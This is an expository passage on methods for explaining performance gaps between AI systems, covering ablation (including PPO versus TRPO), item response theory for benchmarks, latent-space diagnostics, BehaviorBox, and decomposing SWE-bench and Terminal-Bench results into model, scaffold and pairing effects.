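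Settings can interact strongly here too. For a planning program called LPG, changing only the `ri_list` setting raised the average time on the training problems from 30 seconds to 403. When the same change came eighth on the path, it raised the average only from 1.12 seconds to 1.13. A developer who tested each change only against the default would conclude that this one was very harmful.

Because the method picks the single change that helps most at each step, it can miss two changes that help only together. Fawcett and Hoos therefore also ran it backwards from the tuned configuration, each time undoing the change whose removal hurt performance least. The two paths were similar, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that either is the best one.

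### PPO and TRPO

A well-known case of misplaced credit comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), from 2015, limits how much each update can change the program's behavior. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, replaced that limit with a simpler one called clipping, which removes the incentive to change the behavior too much in one update. Programs trained with PPO earned higher rewards, and researchers widely credited clipping for the improvement.

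Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that the standard PPO code also contained nine smaller changes that its paper had barely described or left out. They included rescaling the rewards, choosing the network's initial weights differently and lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues tested both update rules with and without such details on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each score. The table gives the average rewards:

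| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, without the details | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO, with the details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO, without the details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO, with the details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

PPO's original lead is the difference between the last row and the first. The four scores for each robot are enough to divide that lead in both orders and to average the results:

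| | PPO's lead | Replacing the update rule first | Adding the details first | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | rule −56, details +557 | details +259, rule +242 | rule 93, details 408 |
| Hopper | 470 | rule +99, details +371 | details +423, rule +47 | rule 73, details 397 |
| Humanoid | 220 | rule +88, details +132 | details +444, rule −224 | rule −68, details 288 |

The details get more than 80% of the credit on Walker2d and Hopper, and more than 100% on Humanoid, where TRPO with the details beat PPO. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. They also tested PPO without clipping. It did about as well as standard PPO on Hopper and Humanoid but clearly worse on Walker2d, with a reward of 2867 against 3292, so clipping may still help on some tasks.

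They searched for the best set of implementation details for TRPO and added one that PPO cannot use, but they gave PPO the standard set. TRPO's win on Humanoid may therefore come from better-tuned details, so the negative credit for PPO's update rule there is less certain than the large credit for the details.

### Similar tests on language models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much each of several improvements to a small language model's design and training reduced the computation needed to reach a given accuracy. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that a model with all the improvements should need 21.7 times less computation than an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured saving was 7.9 times. The improvements overlap, so combining published savings from separate improvements will probably overestimate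 the total.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested whether Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) outperforms rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) because it in effect selects prompts of middling difficulty. GRPO samples several answers to each training prompt, checks them with a program, and pushes the model towards answers that score better than the group's average, so the model learns nothing from prompts it always or never solves. RFT keeps the correct answers and trains the model to imitate them. If prompt selection explains GRPO's lead, giving RFT the same selection should remove most of that lead.

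Before training, Chaudhry predicted that it would. The experiment used GRPO and RFT to train a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems, with three sets of prompts, one limited to the 73 prompts that the untrained model sometimes solved. On those 73 prompts, GRPO reached 77.8% and RFT reached 66.9%, slightly below the 69.6% that RFT reached on the unfiltered set. GRPO led by 8 to 11 points on every set of prompts.

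Most of the lead must therefore come from something other than the choice of prompts. Letting RFT draw fresh answers from the partly trained model, as GRPO does, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Chaudhry had tuned RFT with 27 trial runs and GRPO with none, so careless tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain the lead. The result covers only one model, one artificial task and three runs per condition.

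The conditions under which a method is used can matter more than its mathematical details. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares four variants of GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model, which differ by at most 4 percentage points. The standard method more than doubled the model's accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but barely helped when the prompt contained only the question.

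Training can also raise scores by teaching a model to present its answers in the expected format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training on school math problems raised accuracy on another math benchmark by 13 points under strict scoring, which requires the expected answer format, but by only 3 points under lenient scoring. A researcher who saw only the strict scores could easily mistake most of this improvement for better reasoning.

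### Ablation inside a model's weights

The parts in all these experiments are modules, settings or training methods, but researchers can also disable some of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmark Profiling* to find out which abilities a benchmark requires. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, recall of long-term knowledge and quantitative reasoning, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each.

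For each ability, they estimated how much every weight matters to the answers. If L is the model's error on the questions for that ability and θ is a weight, the weight's importance is roughly |∂L/∂θ × θ|, an estimate of how much the error would change if the weight were zero. They then set to zero the most important 1.024% of weights in the layers that process each word fragment separately. Also disabling weights in the attention layers, which carry information between word fragments, made the model's text incoherent.

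They ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks and computed an Ability Impact Score:

AIS = (P − P_ablated) / (P − P_chance).

P is the intact model's accuracy, P_ablated is the damaged model's, and P_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A score near 1 means the benchmark depends heavily on the ability, and a negative score means the model does better without it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answers 77.3% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 74.2% after losing its weights for quantitative reasoning. Guessing would score 0, so the AIS is 0.031/0.773 = 0.04.

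Kim and colleagues found that most benchmarks depend on several abilities and that their names can be misleading. LogiQA, a test of logic, relied most on the weights for temporal and commonsense reasoning. Two coding benchmarks depended on the widest range of abilities. In a few cases, disabling an ability raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. The researchers think this removed a distraction, but changes that small could also be due to chance.

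One result casts doubt on the labels given to the weights. Disabling Llama's weights for quantitative reasoning lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 17.9% to 13.6%. That is an AIS of 0.24, six times the AIS on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. Either these weights are used for much besides arithmetic, or the model can do arithmetic without them.

Even with perfect labels, the method would show what a model relies on, not why it beats another model. Suppose model A scores 80, model B scores 70, and each loses 30 points when researchers disable its weights for arithmetic. Both models rely on arithmetic, but the gap is still 10 points, so arithmetic explains none of A's lead.

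In tests by Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 17.9% of Natural Questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B only 4.7%. Yet these two models and a third, from Mistral, have broadly similar ability profiles. Explaining the gap would require giving Qwen something Llama has and seeing whether Qwen's score rises.

### Three checks for any attribution

An attribution deserves more trust if the gap shrinks when researchers equalise the supposed cause, if the result holds when they change the order and scale, and if the attribution predicts cases they did not use to form it.

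GRPO still led when Chaudhry gave both methods the same prompts, so the prompts it selects do not explain its lead. When a shared condition does shrink a gap, the result is weaker evidence of the cause if that condition completes the task for both models. The original scaffold of ComtradeBench, the trade-records benchmark, gave seven models identical perfect files, so it would have closed a gap from almost any cause. Researchers should therefore check that a weaker model can still fail the equalised test.

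The PPO case shows how changing the order can separate a sound claim from a doubtful one. The implementation details raised the reward in both orders on all three robots, so the claim that they helped is sound. The contribution of PPO's update rule changed sign with the order on Walker2d and Humanoid, so the results don't support a general claim that the rule is better.

Researchers can test whether the division depends on the scale by repeating it in log-odds. In the invented example with the scores 50, 54, 62 and 70, the scaffold receives 30% of the gap in percentage points and 31% in log-odds, so its share hardly changes. Gundlach and colleagues found a less stable case, in which the size of the advantage depended on the target accuracy. A modern network needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

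Prediction is the hardest of the three checks because an explanation can fit the data and still fail it. Liu predicted the score of each of the 32 combinations of scaffold parts from the other 31. A formula that gives each part a fixed effect explained 87% of the variation. Adding a term for every pair of parts lowered this to 75%, because the longer formula fit noise. The 87% is less impressive than it looks, since combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, and a formula that captured only this difference would already do well.

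Yang and colleagues used their Shapley values to assemble new agents from the modules of different models. These agents beat the best single model on four of seven kinds of task, by 1.5 to 5.8 points, and matched it on two. On math, the assembled agent solved 83.8% of the problems, while Qwen 2.5 32B running all four modules solved 86.6%. The Shapley values measured each module's contribution in combination with modules run by Llama 3 8B, and that contribution may differ when stronger models run the other modules.

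## Using item response theory to locate a gap

Ablation requires new runs of a system, but often the only data available are old results showing which model solved which task. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for scoring human exams, uses such results to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. These estimates can help locate a gap by showing which tasks a model does better on than its overall score would predict, but they don't show why.

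### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b:

log-odds of success = θ − b, which means that P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The two-parameter model also gives each task a discrimination, a, which is always positive:

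log-odds of success = a × (θ − b).

A task with high discrimination separates stronger models sharply from weaker ones. On a task with low discrimination, ability makes less difference.

Suppose that model A has an ability of 1 and model B has an ability of 0. The table gives their chances on an easy task and on a hard one, with three values of discrimination for the hard task:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
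|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2, a = 1) | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| Hard (b = 1, a = 1) | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| Hard (b = 1, a = 2) | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| Hard (b = 1, a = 0.5) | 50% | 38% | 12 |

The Rasch model covers the first two rows, where a is 1. Model A's lead in log-odds is 1 on both tasks, but in percentage points it is 7 on the easy task and 23 on the hard one. A percentage-point lead that grows on a harder benchmark therefore does not by itself show that the leading model is especially good at hard tasks.

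Multiple-choice questions need one more change, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model sets a minimum chance of success, c:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

With c at 0.25 and a at 1, model B's chance on the hard task rises from 27% to 45%.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The data for IRT form a matrix with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for success or failure. Bulut's matrix for SWE-bench Verified holds 83,000 results. Some matrices have gaps. A textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with 72 models and 1,055 problems, where 11.2% of the cells are empty because developers tested older models on earlier, shorter sets of problems.

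The models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties are both unknown at the start, and estimating either requires knowing the other. A model that solves 60% of its tasks may be strong if the tasks are hard, and a task that 60% of models solve may be hard if the models are strong. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, estimate both by alternating. They start from rough values, hold the task parameters fixed, and find the abilities that best fit the results. Then they hold those abilities fixed and find the task parameters that fit best, repeating both steps until the estimates stop changing.

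The scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted chances of success unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. In the two-parameter model, doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination also leaves them unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average ability to 0. An ability of 1.2 on one benchmark can't be compared with 1.2 on another unless the two benchmarks share some models or tasks.

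When every model attempts every task, a model's Rasch ability depends only on how many tasks it solves, so ranking models by ability or by score gives the same order. In the two-parameter model, ability also depends on which tasks the AI model solves, because success on a task with high discrimination counts for more. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state what they mean by capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different abilities.

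The difference is sometimes tiny. In Bulut's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, abilities from the two formulas correlate at 0.995. The difference was larger in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), which applied the two-parameter model to 29 AI models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The rank correlation between ability and accuracy was 0.857, and GPT-4o's estimated ability was unusually low, with a wide margin of error.

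### Why a higher ability is not a cause

A's higher ability estimate cannot explain why A beats B, because the estimate is calculated from the same results it would have to explain. Takayama and Shimizu warn that "ability" here means performance on a particular benchmark under a particular test procedure, not general intelligence or reasoning skill.

Ability estimates can still predict results well. Bulut simulated tests that picked each new task to match the current estimate of a system's ability. After 25 of the 500 tasks, the estimates correlated at 0.98 with those from the whole benchmark. Someone could use such a test to predict a system's score from a small share of the tasks without learning why it beats another system.

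Researchers can explain a gap when they relate the estimates to something they measured separately. Bulut splits a system's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold, and also lets features of a task account for some of its difficulty. The only feature tested was the software project that a bug came from. Tasks from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, are clearly easier than those from astropy, an astronomy library, but the project explains only 7% of the variation in difficulty.

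A feature can explain a gap only if it differs between the models, as the amount of training data might, or affects one model more than the other. Knowing what makes tasks hard isn't enough. If tasks from astropy are harder for both models by the same amount in log-odds, A's lead in log-odds is the same on astropy as on other projects. Features of the models bring back the problem of confounding, because a model with more training data is often also newer and larger.

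### One scale for models with different strengths

Under both the Rasch and the two-parameter models, the AI model with the higher ability is more likely to succeed on every task, so neither formula can represent a case where A is better at programming and B is better at law.

Suppose that A solves 80% of programming tasks and 40% of law questions, while B solves 40% and 80%. On a benchmark with 50 tasks of each kind, both score 60 and receive the same Rasch ability estimate, although they differ by 40 percentage points on each kind of task. On a benchmark with 80 programming tasks and 20 law questions, A scores 72 and B scores 48, so A appears much more able only because the mix of tasks has changed.

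The two-parameter model can make this worse. If the other models in the matrix differ mainly in programming skill, programming tasks will track overall ability most closely and receive high discrimination. The formula will then give A a higher ability estimate than B even on the balanced benchmark, where their scores are equal. Each model's estimated ability depends partly on which other models the researchers included.

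One remedy is to give each model several abilities. For two abilities,

log-odds of success = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b,

where a₁ and a₂ state how much the task draws on each. In this formula, a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of identifying a person by face or by voice, where good hearing can compensate for a blurred picture. A task that needs both abilities at once, such as translating a legal contract, calls for a different formula.

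The number of abilities needed depends on the benchmarks. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated abilities separately on benchmarks for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the estimates from most benchmarks agreed closely. Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, needed three scales to describe most of the differences among 192 models on eight safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. In *Messier* (2026), agent benchmarks share a common signal, but each also has substantial variation of its own.

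Close agreement between benchmarks can be weak evidence that two leading models have similar profiles. If a sample includes very weak and very strong models, the strong ones will usually do better on everything, so the abilities will correlate highly even though two models of similar strength could have quite different profiles.

### Tasks that depart from the pattern

Psychologists have long worried about unfair exam questions. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a question shows differential item functioning when it unintentionally gives some groups an advantage. The usual test is whether people of equal overall ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

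The same idea applies to two AI models. Let d be the extra advantage that model A has on one task, beyond what its ability predicts:

log-odds for A = θ(A) − b + d
log-odds for B = θ(B) − b

Suppose both models have an ability of 1 and the task has a difficulty of 0.5. B has a 62% chance of solving it. If d is 1, A has an 82% chance. The 20-point difference can't come from overall ability, which is the same for both, so a researcher can ask what is special about this task.

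If every task has its own d, the data cannot separate d from ability, because adding 1 to every d and subtracting 1 from A's ability leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers therefore choose anchor tasks, assume that d is 0 on these, and measure the other tasks against them. The choice of anchors changes the explanation of the gap. Suppose A leads B by 1 in log-odds on programming and ties on law. If the law questions are the anchors, the models have equal ability and A has a special advantage in programming. If the programming tasks are the anchors, A has higher ability and a special weakness in law.

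The largest recent test of differential item functioning on language models compares languages, using the same models for each version of a benchmark. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 102 models on 250 school math problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 general knowledge questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The study then looked for questions that became harder or easier in translation, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. Its anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages.

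On average, 48.3% of the math problems and 31.8% of the general knowledge questions the researchers tested differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift was 1.14 in log-odds for math and 1.50 for general knowledge. Among the questions with significant shifts, this amounts to a change of about 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because questions whose shifts were overestimated by chance are more likely to test as significant.

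Swahili had the highest share of shifted general knowledge questions, at 69%. Questions on science and medicine kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions on business or the humanities. This may be because culture matters more in business and the humanities, but Dhar and colleagues did not test what caused the shifts, and poor translations could also have contributed.

Because the groups are languages, these results don't explain why any particular model beats another, but they do show that a translated benchmark is partly a different test. A model that leads in English may owe its lead to questions that barely separate models in Swahili. Discrimination varied much more between languages than difficulty did. On a measure that is 1 when all languages rank the questions identically and near 0 when they agree only by chance, agreement on the math problems was 0.53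 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model.

### Mapping models and tasks together

Testing for differential item functioning works best when the researcher already has groups to compare. A latent space model looks for the groups. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, place every model and every task at a point on a two-dimensional map and subtract the distance between them from the Rasch formula:

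log-odds of success = θ − b − distance(model, task).

Two models of equal ability can then have different chances on the same task, because one is closer to it on the map. The computer estimates the positions, abilities and difficulties together, using only the record of successes and failures. The map has no labels, so the researcher has to look at tasks that lie close together and work out what they have in common.

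Luo and colleagues mapped 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. They found that questions of the same kind often split into clusters by their correct answer. For example, the 145 navigation questions whose answer is "No" were separate from the 105 whose answer is "Yes".

The models' answers to individual questions show why. In a puzzle called Web of Lies, which asks whether a person is telling the truth, BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. We would expect this pattern if each model gave the same answer every time, so their scores of 49% and 51% may not reflect mediocre reasoning.

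To measure how much such habits matter, Luo and colleagues extended the formula with a term for each model's tendency to do better or worse on questions with a particular correct answer. They compared a version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Phi answered 3,253 questions correctly and DeepSeek 3,239, including 1,086 that only Phi got right and 1,072 that only DeepSeek got right. The answer term raised Phi's score by 0.84 in log-odds and lowered DeepSeek's by 1.30. Removing the term from both scores moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

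It is uncertain whether DeepSeek is really the much better reasoner, with a lead hidden by answer habits, because the size of the effect depends on the formula. Removing the answer term typically moved a model 22 places when Luo and colleagues let each model's answer habits differ between kinds of puzzle, compared with 61 places when they kept the habits the same for every kind.

The other reason comes from an experiment in which 18 models answered 2,399 multiple-choice questions under different scoring methods. One method compared the probabilities each model gave to the labels A, B, C and D. Another left out the labels and compared the probabilities of the full answers. If the statistical correction removed a bias towards certain labels, it should have moved the ranking from the label method closer to the ranking from the full answers, but it moved it further away. With the smallest model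 excluded, the correction lowered the rank correlation between the two from 0.98 to 0.88. The corrected ranking is therefore not the one a test without labels would have produced.

The map does improve predictions. Luo and colleagues hid some results for 100 models and predicted them with and without the map, allowing for answer habits on each kind of puzzle both times. Adding the map lowered the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.105. So the models differ systematically in ways that neither overall ability nor answer habits capture, although the map doesn't show what those ways are.

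### Searching for differences without a benchmark

All these methods need tasks with right and wrong answers. BehaviorBox (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead searches ordinary text for the kinds of passage that one model predicts better than another.

It works in three steps:

1. For each word in a large collection of text, the software records 768 numbers that describe the word's meaning and context, and the probability that each of the two models gave to that word.
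2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a small number of patterns, looks for patterns in these records. It has 3,000 patterns available and uses about 50 per word. Tjuatja and Neubig gave the two probabilities extra weight, because otherwise the network could ignore them.
3. For each pattern, the software collects up to 50 words that fit it best. It keeps the pattern only if the two models' probabilities differ enough on those words. A language model then describes what the words have in common, and the researchers correct or discard poor descriptions.

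Tjuatja and Neubig applied this method to about 80 million words with Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models. Larger models predicted unusual styles, such as archaic spelling and dialect, better than smaller ones did. The chat version of the smaller Llama model was much worse than the original at predicting text overall, but it was better on 17 of the 26 patterns that separated the two, many of them in stories and everyday phrases. Comparing models of the same size from different families produced the most patterns, even though their overall scores were nearly identical.

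The selection rule keeps only patterns on which the models differ, so a list of them proves little by itself. A better test is whether the patterns predict anything new. Tjuatja and Neubig used the patterns to choose eight character strings, such as tabs and commas, that one model should produce more often than the other. They then had the larger Llama and OLMo models write 500 texts each without a prompt. Six of the eight strings appeared significantly more often in the texts of the predicted model.

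BehaviorBox finds differences that nobody thought to test, whereas a latent space model can only sort the tasks already in a benchmark. But predicting the next word in an old book is very different from solving a task, and BehaviorBox doesn't estimate how much any pattern contributes to a gap in benchmark scores. It also needs the probabilities a model assigns to words, which some companies don't release. The patterns it finds are best used as ideas for experiments. If one model predicts HTML code better, for example, a researcher could check whether its lead on web programming tasks disappears when the tasks use another format.

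### How reliable the estimates are

IRT was developed for exams in which thousands of people answer perhaps a hundred questions. AI benchmarks usually have a few dozen models and thousands of tasks instead. This makes a model's ability easy to estimate and a task's parameters hard to estimate, because the ability estimate uses results from thousands of tasks, while the difficulty estimate uses results from only a few dozen models. If 15 of 30 equally able models solve a task, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 33% and 67%, an uncertainty of about 0.7 in log-odds in each direction. Running each model more often doesn't solve this problem because, as Takayama and Shimizu note, repeated runs reduce noise but don't add test takers.

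Researchers can test a method for fitting the formulas by choosing the true abilities and difficulties, generating artificial results from them, and checking whether the method recovers the chosen values. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods this way in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. One of the four is a neural network of the kind that *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies to 41,871 questions.

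Older methods sometimes could not handle large benchmarks. The faster ones could, but they gave unreliable task parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Abilities often don't follow one, because a benchmark may include a cluster of weak models and a cluster of strong ones. Bulut cites the study's finding that 30 test takers are too few to recover task parameters well.

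Simpler formulas hold up better. In Bulut's simulations, each with at least 27 test takers, estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones and abilities at 0.99. These simulations used a Rasch-type formula and drew abilities from bell curves, which are favorable conditions. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), the Rasch formula ranked 15 AI models exactly as their scores did. With the two-parameter formula, the fit never converged on a solution and produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1. Under the Rasch formula, an ability of 11.1 would mean solving a task of average difficulty about 99.998% of the time.

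Dhar and colleagues found the same weakness with about 100 AI models. They used each formula to choose the most informative half of the general knowledge questions, then checked whether that half ranked new AI models in the same order as the full set. The median rank correlation was 1.00 for the Rasch formula, 0.83 for the two-parameter formula and 0.69 for the three-parameter formula, about the same as choosing questions at random.

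*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 models and found that they barely changed when any one model was left out, with average correlations of at least 0.97. This shows that no single model dominates the estimates, but not that 12 models are enough. Each new estimate uses 11 of the same models, so any error due to having so few would mostly remain.

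Ability is the most reliable estimate, but it is only another form of the score. The estimates that could locate a gap, such as discrimination or one model's advantage on a particular task, are the least reliable. If each model attempts a task only once, A's success and B's failure may also be due to luck.

A researcher who suspects that A is better at tasks with long inputs can pool those tasks and estimate one advantage from hundreds of results, which is more precise than estimating an advantage for each task. As with the subjects in MMLU-Pro, though, similar tasks add less precision than their number suggests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found signs of such similarity in results from more than 4,000 models, where success on one question helped to predict success on another even after allowing for ability.

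## Separating the model from its scaffold

Item response theory usually gives each system one ability score, but to explain a gap between two models, a researcher needs to know how much of that score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Public leaderboards can help because some models appear with several scaffolds and some scaffolds with several models.

### Adding a model's ability to a scaffold's

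Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, start from the Rasch formula and replace the system's ability with a sum:

log-odds of success = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − b,

where b is the difficulty of the task. The sum implies that a scaffold adds the same amount, in log-odds, to every model.

It also predicts results for pairs of model and scaffold that nobody has run. Suppose model A has an ability of 1.2 in scaffold X and 0.7 in scaffold Y, so X adds 0.5 more than Y. If model B has an ability of 0.4 in X, its predicted ability in Y is −0.1, which gives it a 48% chance on a task of difficulty 0. As in the Rasch formula, only differences are meaningful, in this case differences between models or between scaffolds.

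Such predictions could save money, since running one system on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500. They also let researchers combine leaderboards, which rarely share whole systems but often share models or scaffolds.

Ge and colleagues tested the formula by predicting held-out results from systems whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but not together. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The formula reached 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done in a computer terminal. An ordinary Rasch model fitted with the held-out results included did only slightly better, at 0.949 and 0.935.

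These predictions are good, but they are weak evidence that the two abilities add. Predicting from each task's average success rate, with no information about the system, scored 0.852 and 0.839, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Ge and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the abilities on SWE-bench Verified. The sum scored 0.939, as did a formula in which some models respond more strongly to scaffolds than others. Taking only the larger of the two abilities scored 0.937. These scores are too close to show which formula is right.

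The predicted abilities were also off by an average of 0.79 for 30 hidden systems, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a predicted 69%. Ge and colleagues warn that the sum may stop working as companies train more models alongside specialized scaffolds.

### Scaffolds that suit one model and not another

Liu and colleagues, in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, tested whether scaffolds help all models equally. Only 61 of the 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions they studied named a single usable model, which left 55 combinations of 34 scaffolds and 30 models. They tested nine interactions, each involving two scaffolds and two models that had run in both. To see how much the choice of tasks could have affected the result, they randomly resampled the 500 tasks 100,000 times. Six of the nine were significant after Holm's correction.

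In two cases, the order of the scaffolds depended on the model. The scaffold epam-ai-run beat agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, an interaction of 75.5 tasks, or 15 percentage points. It also beat autocoderover with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lost to it with GPT-4o, an interaction of 83 tasks. GPT-4o solved 26% of the tasks in epam-ai-run and 38% to 39% in the other two, according to Bulut. A fixed correction for the scaffold therefore could not turn such scores into a ranking of the models.

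Redrawing the tasks doesn't account for variation between repeat submissions of the same system, which typically differed by 27 tasks. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so this much variation would typically produce one of about √2 × 27, or 38 tasks, even if the scaffolds helped both models equally. The 44-task interaction between epam-ai-run and sweagent is not much larger. The two reversals are about twice as large, which makes them more convincing.

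Liu and colleagues found that an additive formula explains 98.9% of the variation in scores across the 20 combinations where models and scaffolds overlap. But with ten scaffolds and seven models, the formula has 16 adjustable numbers for 20 scores, so it would have fitted almost any data closely.

### A term for the pair

Bulut adds a term that lets each pairing depart from the sum:

ability of a run = μ(model) + γ(scaffold) + δ(pair).

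The last term, δ, is the part of ability that the model and the scaffold don't explain. Ge and colleagues' formula is the special case in which δ is always zero. Bulut assumes that each of the three kinds of effect follows a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its variance. Each kind's share of the variation in ability is its variance divided by the sum of all three variances.

Across all 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, the variance is 1.66 for models (53% of the three combined), 1.19 for scaffolds (38%) and 0.29 for model-scaffold pairs (9%).

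The 38% for scaffolds is hard to trust, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds have run only one model. A run whose model and scaffold appear in no other run adds almost no evidence about how to divide the credit between them. If such a run's ability is 2 above average, a strong model in an ordinary scaffold would explain the result as well as an ordinary model in a strong scaffold. The formula divides the credit using its estimates of how much models and scaffolds vary in general, giving 1.06 (53%) to the model, 0.76 (38%) to the scaffold and 0.18 (9%) to the pair.

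Bulut therefore repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold had run only one model, until no more runs dropped out. This left a connected core of 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds. The table compares the shares there with those in other sets of runs:

| Runs | Number of runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
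| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The core of SWE-bench Verified is small, so the estimated shares of the variation are imprecise. Bulut simulated 100 new sets of results from the fitted formula and refitted the formula to each. The intervals run from 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pair. On the core alone, scaffolds could account for more than a third of the variation.

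Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives a clearer answer because more of its models and scaffolds were tested in multiple combinations. Of its 55 models, 29 appear in more than one scaffold, and most runs attempted each task five times. Across all its runs, the intervals are 82% to 93% for the model, 4% to 14% for the scaffold and 2% to 6% for the pair. Its reference scaffold, Terminus 2, accounts for 33 of the runs. Bulut refitted the formula without those runs and compared each model's estimated effect with its ability in Terminus 2. The correlation across 25 models was 0.95, so the formula can estimate how strong a model is from its runs in other scaffolds.

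The pair term is still necessary on both benchmarks. In the SWE-bench core, leaving it out made the fit much worse, while leaving out the scaffold term made no significant difference (p = 0.11). Each run has 500 results, so the test can detect even small departures from the sum of the model and scaffold effects, but these departures are not negligible. The standard deviation of the pair effects is 0.56 in the SWE-bench core, and an effect of that size raises a 50% chance to 64%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it is 0.31, which would raise the same chance to 58%. Many of the gaps people want to explain are smaller than that.

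Bulut points out that, besides the interaction, δ includes luck and anything that the leaderboard's labels don't show, such as a newer version of the scaffold or more attempts.

These results are compatible with the reversals Liu and colleagues found. In the core, Bulut compared pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds. The order of the models reversed in 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gap was small both times. Models differ more than scaffolds do, so the best scaffold can change with the model while the order of the models mostly stays the same.

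### Artificial leaderboards and hidden runs

Bulut tested whether the method can recover known variances by generating 160 artificial leaderboards, each with 15 models, 6 scaffolds and results for 30% or 60% of the possible pairs. The estimated variances were close to the true ones. For example, when the true variances were 0.64 for scaffolds and 1.00 for pairs, the estimates averaged 0.75 and 0.83.

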